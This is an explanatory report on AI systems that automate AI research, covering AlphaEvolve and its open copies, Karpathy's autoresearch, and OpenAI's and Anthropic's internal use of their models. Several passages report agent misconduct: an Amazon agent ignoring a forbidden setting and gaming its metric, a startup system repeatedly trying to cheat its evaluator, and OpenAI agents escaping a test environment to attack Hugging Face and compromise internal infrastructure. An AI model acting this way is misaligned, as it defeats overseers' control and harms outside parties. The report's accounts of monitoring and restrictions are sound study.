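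Sharma tested OpenEvolve on a problem from Google's paper, which is to fit 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlapping, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358. OpenEvolve began with rings of circles that scored about 1.87. It reached 2.18 with a hexagonal pattern by generation 10 and 2.32 with a grid by generation 100. To get past this plateau, Sharma changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. OpenEvolve then wrote a program that called a standard numerical optimiser, and this program scored 2.634.

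The launch post describes OpenEvolve's score of 2.634 as matching AlphaEvolve's result to within 0.04%. This is generous, because the record that AlphaEvolve had broken was also roughly 2.634. OpenEvolve had rebuilt the method but missed most of AlphaEvolve's improvement on that record. For this run, Sharma rented Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google itself.

Four months later, Sakana AI, which had helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, released ShinkaEvolve, also under Apache 2.0. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports that the system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 attempts, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. Much of the reduction comes from not testing near-duplicates. ShinkaEvolve measures how closely a new program's code resembles earlier ones, and if they are too similar, it asks a language model whether the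 difference is meaningful. It also tracks which rented models have produced the largest improvements and uses those more often. One of its rules for choosing parents comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that it compares each score with the median of the group instead of a fixed 50%.

ShinkaEvolve can use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It needs fewer attempts and therefore fewer paid requests, but Lange and colleagues warn that fees for heavy use could still prevent some people from using it.

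*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open framework, appeared in October. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, and it beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result using an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. With equal budgets, it did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less direct because CodeEvolve's developers used Google's published scores instead of running the two systems side by side.

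| System | Released | Terms | Models used or supported | Circle-packing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Proprietary, on general sale since July 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 2.6358 |
| OpenEvolve | May 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.634 at launch |
| ShinkaEvolve | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek | Above AlphaEvolve's, within 150 attempts |
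| CodeEvolve | October 2025 | Open source | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Above AlphaEvolve's |

OpenEvolve has also improved since its launch, and its page on PyPI, a library of software packages, now lists state-of-the-art circle packing among its results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), a longer study of AlphaEvolve's mathematics, named OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open implementations that followed AlphaEvolve.

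Circle packing is an easy test for an open-source copy. The evaluator takes only a few lines of code and runs on an ordinary computer, and Google had already shown what score was achievable. The margins are also tiny, as AlphaEvolve beat the old record by less than 0.1%. The results are good evidence that outsiders could rebuild the search and soon made it more efficient, but weaker evidence that an open version could have found the savings in Google's data centres.

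### What outsiders could not copy

An outsider could not repeat the search for Google's scheduling rule without Google's simulator and the records of past workloads that feed it. The rule is public, so a company with its own data centre could try it. But Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so the company would have to test whether it helped with its own mix of jobs. The search for the kernel rule timed each candidate on real TPUs, using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. An outsider could run a similar search on a rented chip but could not use the result to speed up Gemini's training.

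ShinkaEvolve came closest to Google's work on training. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, or experts, in a layer. Training can go wrong if most tokens go to the same few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to look for a better penalty. Each test required training a model, so they used a small one with 556 million parameters and stopped the search after 30 rounds. The resulting penalty combines an existing one with a new term that applies only to experts that receive almost no tokens. The new term is stronger when a few experts receive most of the layer's tokens.

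Sakana AI then trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to see whether the new penalty still worked. *ShinkaEvolve* reports that, compared with the existing penalty, the new one reduced inefficient token routing by 5.81% and raised the average score across seven benchmarks by 1.73%. The formula is in the paper, so any developer can use it, and a company with a much larger model may gain more from it than Sakana AI.

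Few people know how to set up the search well, whether in AlphaEvolve or its open-source copies. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they put in many months of work to discover which goals and constraints led it to valid solutions. Google DeepMind's announcement, however, says that its researchers set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours. The slides for *OpenEvolve Talk for Applied AI Summit 2025* (2025) list a need for "human ingenuity in formulating the problem", although OpenEvolve's PyPI page says "No human guidance needed". People do not gain this skill by reading a published method, but those outside Google can acquire it by using the open versions.

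### How the value of a saving grows with its owner

A discovery that cuts computing costs by a given percentage saves an owner money in direct proportion to what they spend on computing. For example, a 1% cut in training costs would save $10 million on a $1 billion training programme and $5,000 on a $500,000 one.

The same arithmetic affects who looks for such discoveries. If the search costs $20,000, the owner of the $1 billion programme gets its money back 500 times over, while the smaller owner recovers only a quarter of it. A large company can therefore afford to search all of its software for savings of a fraction of a percent, but a small project that did the same would lose money on most searches, even with equally good tools and complete freedom to change its code.

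AlphaEvolve counts against the expectation in the 2005 essay that resources would matter less as tools improved. It is a better tool that made improvements easier to find, but Google had far more computing to apply them to than anyone who copied AlphaEvolve. Google also used open work, since FlashAttention was a published method with open code before AlphaEvolve improved Google's version of it.

However, if 2,000 projects that each spend $500,000 all adopt an open improvement worth 1%, they save $10 million in total, as much as the single large owner. Smaller projects may also have more waste to remove. Doubling the speed of training, as Klarna did, would save $250,000 on a $500,000 project, or 50 times what the 1% improvement saves. The large owner still keeps its own saving after publication, so the total benefit in this example rises from $10 million to $20 million.

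The total depends on how widely the improvement applies. A tiling rule for one kind of TPU may help few people outside Google, whereas ShinkaEvolve's penalty could help anyone who trains a mixture of experts. A bigger difficulty is that the $10 million in savings is spread across many small projects. Each saves $5,000, which isn't enough to pay for a $20,000 search, so they must pool their money or wait for somebody with another reason to publish. Sakana AI hoped its code would speed up other people's research, but it could also use the publicity to recruit. Its announcement of ShinkaEvolve ends by directing readers who want to make "the AI that improves AI" to its careers page.

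## The autoresearch experiments on a single GPU

The open copies of AlphaEvolve gave outsiders Google's search method, but anyone who wanted to speed up the training of a language model still had to supply the training code and a way to score it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, released autoresearch, a package that includes both and runs on one GPU. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result is better. Karpathy released the package under the MIT licence, which is open-source but not copyleft.

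### One cycle

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) splits the work among three files. The first prepares the training text and computes the score, and it stays fixed. The second holds the model and the training procedure, about 630 lines, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The user writes the third, a page of instructions in plain English. OSS Insight quotes one instruction: "Do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue."

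In each cycle, the agent edits the training file and starts a training run that always stops after five minutes. It then reads a single score, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen before. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, so better predictions lower the score. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next cycle from it. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

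Each run has the same five-minute limit, so a larger model improves the score only if its benefits outweigh its slower training. But a faster GPU completes more training in that time, so people with different machines can't compare their scores.

A gain in the training code gives the next cycle a better starting point, but it does not make the agent any better at finding improvements. As Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, the agent adjusts the training of a different and much smaller model. The agent is usually a far more capable model, such as Anthropic's Claude.

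### Twenty changes from 700 experiments

Karpathy's best-known run lasted two days. Kahn reports that the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Some fixed oversights. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), the agent found a scaling factor missing from the model's attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one.

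Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model in nanochat, his open-source kit for training small chatbots. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs takes to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. The 20 changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Apidog reports a time of 1.65 hours after a second round of autoresearch.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figure of about $73 for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, 700 five-minute runs on one GPU would cost about $175 and take 58 hours. That is longer than two days, so Karpathy may have used more than one GPU. If he kept an eight-GPU machine busy for 48 hours, the cost was closer to $1,150. Garry's List reproduces his chart of a shorter session, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments.

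| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Estimated GPU cost | Cost per kept change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session, one GPU | 83 | 15 | $21 | $1.40 |
| Two-day run, if on one GPU | 700 | 20 | $175 | $9 |
| Two-day run, if on eight GPUs | 700 | 20 | $1,150 | $58 |

The agent's fee comes on top of this, but it can be small for a subscriber. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of online posts, mentions a user who ran 458 rounds overnight on 12% of a weekly Claude allowance, which would be worth about $6 if the subscription cost $200 a month. Paying by the token can cost far more. In *LLMZero* (2026), a study of agents that tune a later stage of training, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 cost $635 to $1,146 per task in fees, plus GPU time worth roughly $1,500 to $2,100 at $3 an hour. Because of the fees, the researchers limited it to 6 to 9 training runs, while a simpler system with fixed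 prompts got 16.

### Whether each improvement gets cheaper

The cost of an accepted change is the cost of one experiment multiplied by the number of experiments needed to find it. Experiments are now much cheaper: training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy could train a better model for $73, and a 1.65-hour run costs about $40. Individuals can now run tests that only a laboratory could once afford, as the 2005 essay predicted.

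The number of experiments per kept change seems to be rising, however. It was about 6 in the short session and 35 in the two-day run, although the two runs used models of different sizes. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* allows a closer comparison between two sessions. One lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773 in 89 experiments. The other reached 0.9697 in 126, but it began by applying earlier findings. If those findings contributed as much as the first session's whole gain of 0.0206, the second session's new changes lowered the score by only about 0.0076.

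Other researchers have seen the same flattening. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran nine tuning methods for 24 hours each on autoresearch's task and found no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that agents stall well before they use up their budget, because they become more conservative as their record of past attempts grows. It proposes restarting from the best version so far with an agent that has no record of earlier attempts.

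A longer record also takes more tokens to read. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) notes that the agent rereads its whole history before every experiment. If each result adds 100 tokens, the 700th experiment requires reading about 70,000 tokens, and all 700 together require about 25 million. The paper proposes a design that keeps token use per experiment constant. A better agent might also need fewer experiments, but autoresearch doesn't produce one, so its users have to wait for a company to release one.

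Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether the job needs a language model. A statistical method from 2011 that adjusted only 14 settings in the code reached an average score of 0.9768. Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the whole file, reached 0.9770. The difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Claude made 30% of the proposals and a conventional optimiser made the rest. These results partly support critics who told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating such searches. Karpathy had replied that one well-known AutoML method was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent could write any code and look things up on the internet. The agents in this test had no internet access.

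### Many copies, limited pooling

Within about three weeks of the release, programmers had made 11,725 forks of the code, according to Repo Appraisals. Some adapted it to Macs, Windows or AMD chips. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes about 20 experiments on a MacBook Air. Tobias Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, told his followers that 37 overnight experiments on internal company data had produced a 19% gain.

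Knight's WIRED article *I Built a Self-Improving AI, and So Can You* (2026) describes how Claude ran autoresearch for a few days on a desktop AI computer. An early model could only repeat words such as "end" and "beginning", while later ones were more coherent. Knight then used a tool from the startup Prime Intellect to train a model that finds and summarises research papers for a newsletter. Claude generated much of the training data from about 100 old entries, and another model graded the results. After less than a day the new model was useful, though it chose too many papers and its summaries were rather generic.

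Karpathy wanted people to combine their results. Exobrain (2026) reports that he released AgentHub, a collaboration site for agents, and hoped for something like SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to the search for alien signals. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, he suggested that agents post their findings on autoresearch's public forum, as his own agent had done.

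People shared code and logs freely, but there is little sign that their improvements accumulated in one place. Repo Appraisals found that the main repository had stopped changing and that development had moved to the forks. Scores from different machines weren't comparable, and a company like Shopify had no need to publish what worked on its private data. The closest thing to a shared collection of improvements was nanochat, which took in autoresearch's changes and had already borrowed many from another open project, modded-nanogpt. According to Mintlify, a submission to nanochat must beat the current record, work for models of different depths and keep the code readable. Somebody reviews each contribution, as in ordinary open-source development, and the agents mainly increased the number of contributions.

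Some changes that pass the test are also harmful. Prime Intellect ran agents on a similar contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible, then removed the accumulated changes one at a time. In the most thorough clean-up, which also retuned some settings, removing harmful components lowered the record by about 20 steps.

The fullest account of failures comes from a company. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of applying the method to Amazon's book recommendations, in more than 220 experiments with Claude as the agent. In one system, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a failure and forbade it. It also found that it could raise its score by splitting books into ever smaller clusters, which made the categories useless. In a separate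 system, six suggestions included the customer's next purchase 3.79% of the time, and a single agent raised this to only 4.17%. The figure peaked at 6.90% after the team added one agent to repair code before each run and another to suggest a new direction when progress stopped. The team estimates that automation saved about eight weeks of an engineer's work.

### From small models to larger ones

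A five-minute test favours settings that help a model learn quickly at the start, which may not suit a full training run. One example is batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates. In Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026), a public log of one run, the agent improved the score by repeatedly halving the batch, down to 131,072 tokens. But in February, nanochat's full training run had become faster, falling from 2.91 hours to 2.76, when the batch size increased to a million tokens.

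Karpathy's 11% gain is direct evidence that changes found on a smaller model can carry over to a larger one, because the agent searched on a 12-layer model and the leaderboard model has 24 layers. But the larger model still costs less than $50 to train, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classes it as an anecdote.

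*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) found that some gains reversed when its agent moved from one image classifier to another. The first had 5.8 million parameters and sorted pictures into 10 categories; the second had 22 million parameters and sorted them into 100. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training pictures, lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger one's by 0.77. The agent kept its old settings and rechecked them only after a person told it to. The task changed along with the model, so size may not have been the cause. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found that seven design changes that helped language models with 1.2 billion parameters still helped at 3 billion, but their ranking changed.

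A careful project therefore has to repeat its best findings at a larger scale, as Chandran and colleagues did with one of Amazon's systems, and these larger runs are expensive. A five-minute experiment costs about 25 cents, while a full nanochat run of 1.80 hours costs about $43. Testing 20 changes separately at full size would cost about $860, nearly five times the one-GPU estimate for finding them.

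### Who benefits from a cheap loop

Prime Intellect's chief executive, Vincent Weisser, told Knight that if every company had the tools to train its own models, their combined creativity would achieve "far more than any handful of labs can". Autoresearch gives this hope some support, because someone with one GPU and a few dollars can now do a kind of research that used to require a specialist, and can keep the resulting model.

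But the code is equally free to a company with thousands of GPUs. Karpathy wrote that "All LLM frontier labs will do this" and described swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones. At 35 experiments per kept change, 35 GPUs would find about one change in each five-minute round, and all 20 in under two hours. Adding more agents beyond that might help less, because good ideas build on earlier ones and teams of agents also stall, even when they share what they find. The company's greater advantage is that it can afford the large runs needed to confirm the changes and, as with AlphaEvolve, gains more from the same percentage saving. An 11% cut saves about $5 on a nanochat run and would save $1.1 million on a $10 million run, if the changes still worked.

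Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the long first stage of training. Fortune (2026) described the job as more or less a continuation of autoresearch. The original code remains public, but Anthropic decides whether to publish what the team discovers. Investors are also funding this kind of work, and Brandom's *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026) reports that the startup Recursive Superintelligence launched with $650 million. The next month, according to Clauday, the company's automated system beat a record that volunteers had spent two years improving by hand, but it also repeatedly tried to cheat its evaluator.

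Most people who run autoresearch also depend on a frontier lab for the agent. Knight observed that Anthropic had exposed the risk of relying on one supplier when it decided to block certain requests to its Fable 5 model. Open-weight models avoid this dependence, with some loss of quality. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.9814, compared with 0.9770 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it ran on the same GPU as the training. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports 0.9788 from a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen further trained for the task, although differences in set-up make the comparison rough. A single GPU can therefore run the whole loop without a rented model, as long as someone continues to release the weights.

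## How OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to build the next ones

Most people who run autoresearch pay for an agent from a company that runs a much larger loop of the same kind. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own model edits code that helps train its successor, and staff can use the successor before anyone outside the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to improve the training of later versions. Both companies published figures on this work in 2026, but they chose what to count and keep most of their methods private.

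### Agents in OpenAI's research organisation

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

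By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was already 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The dollar figures are based on customer prices and, as The Rundown AI points out, don't show what OpenAI itself spends to run the models. An outsider paying those prices for 250 working days would spend $150,000 to match the median researcher and $1.75 million to match the one at the 90th percentile. These figures measure consumption, so an agent that works all day without making progress raises them as much as one that finds a serious bug.

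OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for less time than the people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, which overstates the result because the figure measures only running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, including the time of agents that other agents started. Under this method, four agents that each spend two hours on the same bad idea count as a full workday.

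The success rates are a closer measure of useful work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025. With more compute, researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents.

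People still set the research priorities, decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also says that compute limits progress and may become a more important constraint as agents remove other obstacles.

### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged into production, so it leaves out many scripts and experiments. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

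Anthropic adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, but the count still measures quantity rather than quality. If research had sped up eightfold too, the company would now finish a year's work in about six and a half weeks.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). "Led" is defined using a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works fully autonomously. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

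IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. It took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 task types in its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels on the scale. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level at which AI collaborates with people, and none was fully autonomous.

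Claude was therefore grading its own role, and any tendency to overrate that role would raise the result. Even an accurate grade would measure who does the work, not how quickly it is finished. If Claude takes over supervising a three-week training run, the share of work led by AI goes up, but the run still takes three weeks.

Anthropic did save time by using its own model to port Claude to AMD chips. Willison (2026) transcribed parts of the video that Anthropic showed investors in November before selling shares to the public. In it, co-founder Tom Brown says that moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days and wrote or adapted almost all the kernels. 李 writes in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that Brown had told an AMD conference earlier in the year that one engineer set Claude to work and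 left it running over a weekend.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026), the three days covered prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, for one model at a useful level of performance, not a full move of Claude's training and operations. The port matters mostly because it gives Anthropic another supplier of compute, which may speed up its research later.

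Anthropic also reports tests that look more like the autoresearch experiments. At each release, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't directly measure gains in real training runs.

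In another test, agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

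Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for Claude. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments when the person's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results are consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities.

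### Faster tasks and overall progress

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project becomes 1.78 times as fast. If it becomes 100 times as fast, the project reaches only 1.98, and it can never reach 2. Anthropic has already met this problem, because human code review became a bottleneck once engineers were producing so much more code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used similar reasoning to argue that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his model.

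Anthropic's estimate of the overall speedup is much lower than its code figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, judged its internal research to be significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. This comes closest to a measure of overall speed, though it is the company's assessment of itself. Research can also speed up without models improving at the same rate, because each new gain may be harder to find and large training runs still need a lot of compute.

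Staff surveys give higher numbers. In a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report had little value as evidence about risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR's earlier studies had found that people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

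### Compute multipliers and the commercial case for secrecy

A company that finds a faster way to train models has a strong financial reason to keep it private. Brown explained the advantage to investors using "total effective compute", a company's physical computing capacity multiplied by all the compute multipliers it has discovered. With a 4x multiplier, 25 units of compute train a model that would otherwise need 100. The company can save the other 75 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Brown said that multipliers stack and give Anthropic an advantage that is "hard to replicate".

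Suppose a company has found three multipliers, of 4x, 2x and 1.5x. Together they give 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12, so a model that once needed 100 units of hardware now needs about 8.3. A rival has the same 100 units but has found no multipliers. The table shows what happens if the company publishes some of its work.

| What the company publishes | Company's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Company's lead |
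|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 100 | 12 times |
| The 1.5x multiplier | 1,200 | 150 | 8 times |
| The 2x multiplier | 1,200 | 200 | 6 times |
| The 4x multiplier | 1,200 | 400 | 3 times |
| All three | 1,200 | 1,200 | None |

Publishing a multiplier divides the company's lead by that multiplier, though the company's own compute is unchanged. If 100 units cost $1 billion, publishing the 4x multiplier helps the rival as much as giving it $3 billion in hardware. The company does worse still if the rival has a secret of its own. With a private 3x multiplier that works alongside the published 4x, the rival also reaches 1,200 units, and it doesn't have to publish anything in return.

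If the rival were instead an open project with one unit, publishing the 4x multiplier would raise the project from 1 to 4, which would hardly threaten a company with 1,200. But anything the company publishes also reaches every large competitor, so keeping the multiplier secret from them means keeping it from small projects too.

Brown used 4x as an illustration, and the extracts don't include the number or size of Anthropic's actual multipliers. He was also speaking to people who might buy the company's shares. Multiplying the factors is only accurate if the methods are independent. If two of them remove the same waste, the second adds little. Many real discoveries are far smaller than 4x, like AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training. The method may also be hard to find but easy to copy, in which case the advantage would last only until competitors learned it.

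Even small savings on research compute would still be worth a lot of money. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research took just over half, a 1% saving on that part would be worth about $45 million in six months.

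### What the companies gain from a private loop

Early access to new models is one advantage. Anthropic's charts show a period of internal access to Mythos Preview before its release. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from roughly $165 in July to $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the jump began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, staff had the model a little over a month before customers did. OpenAI has not confirmed this. A month is also a modest lead unless each new model greatly shortens the work on the next.

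The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, suggested reversing the arrangement to slow self-improvement. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition. A competitor could probably still advance it by using the best model to build a better one, but the rule would remove the leader's head start.

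Unlike UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that kept its best tools for itself, both laboratories sell many of their tools and use the revenue to buy compute. In August, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quoted *Financial Times* figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more per chip. An open project that gives away its improvements has no such income to fund the next ones.

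A company also has a private record of what its researchers and agents tried. Anthropic could find 129 wrong turns to study because it had the full sessions, including the failures that scientists usually leave out of papers. Autoresearch users had no such shared record, which is a weakness of the open experiments. A company can require every team to use the same tests and record results in the same place, so that an agent doesn't repeat a colleague's failed experiment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown how much time this saves.

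### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can check how a company uses its own models to build new ones only as far as the company allows. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even so, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. But other experts can't examine that evidence, and METR found that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

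Secrecy doesn't always get in the way this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The subject may explain the difference, since a report on how agents misbehave can leave out training methods, while a report on the pace of research has to discuss the discoveries themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

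In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have shared measurements much more readily than methods. Both used public frameworks from Epoch AI to classify their research, which makes their reports somewhat easier to compare.

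Keeping methods private also leads to repeated work. If five laboratories each spend $20 million to find the same multiplier, $80 million of the $100 million total buys nothing new for the field. They may also repeat each other's failures. Outsiders cannot tell how common this is, because they would need to see the records of at least two competitors.

Leaks reduce both the waste and the advantage. Researchers who change employers remember what worked, and rivals can learn from a paper where to look even if it omits the method. Suppose a company finds a new 2x multiplier every six months and each stays secret for a year. At any time it has two that its rivals lack, so its lead over a rival that only copies is a factor of 2 × 2, or 4. The lead stays at 4 because an old secret leaks whenever the company finds a new one. More generally, if multipliers of size m arrive every d years and stay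 secret for T years, the lead is m^(T/d).

The lead therefore depends on how long secrets last compared with the time between discoveries. If the company's own models helped it find a 2x multiplier every three months, the same year of secrecy would give it a 16x lead. Brown told investors that Claude would eventually discover multipliers by itself, at an accelerating rate. If he is right, secrecy will become more valuable even if leaks remain as common as they are now. But a rival with equally good agents would make its own discoveries, which would shrink the lead.

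### Restrictions inside the laboratories

The 2005 essay predicted that owners would restrict modification even among their own staff. OpenAI imposed such restrictions in the summer of 2026, though mainly for safety. In July, a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the isolated environments used for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

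From 7 August, researchers also had to run Astra in higher-security environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cybersecurity abilities. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. By those figures, the other models already had nearly three times as many GPUs as the Astra class, and the total fell by only about 2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may redirect research without slowing it down.

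Anthropic restricts its agents too. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system can block an agent's action before it happens, and that in August it blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002%. Another system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer.

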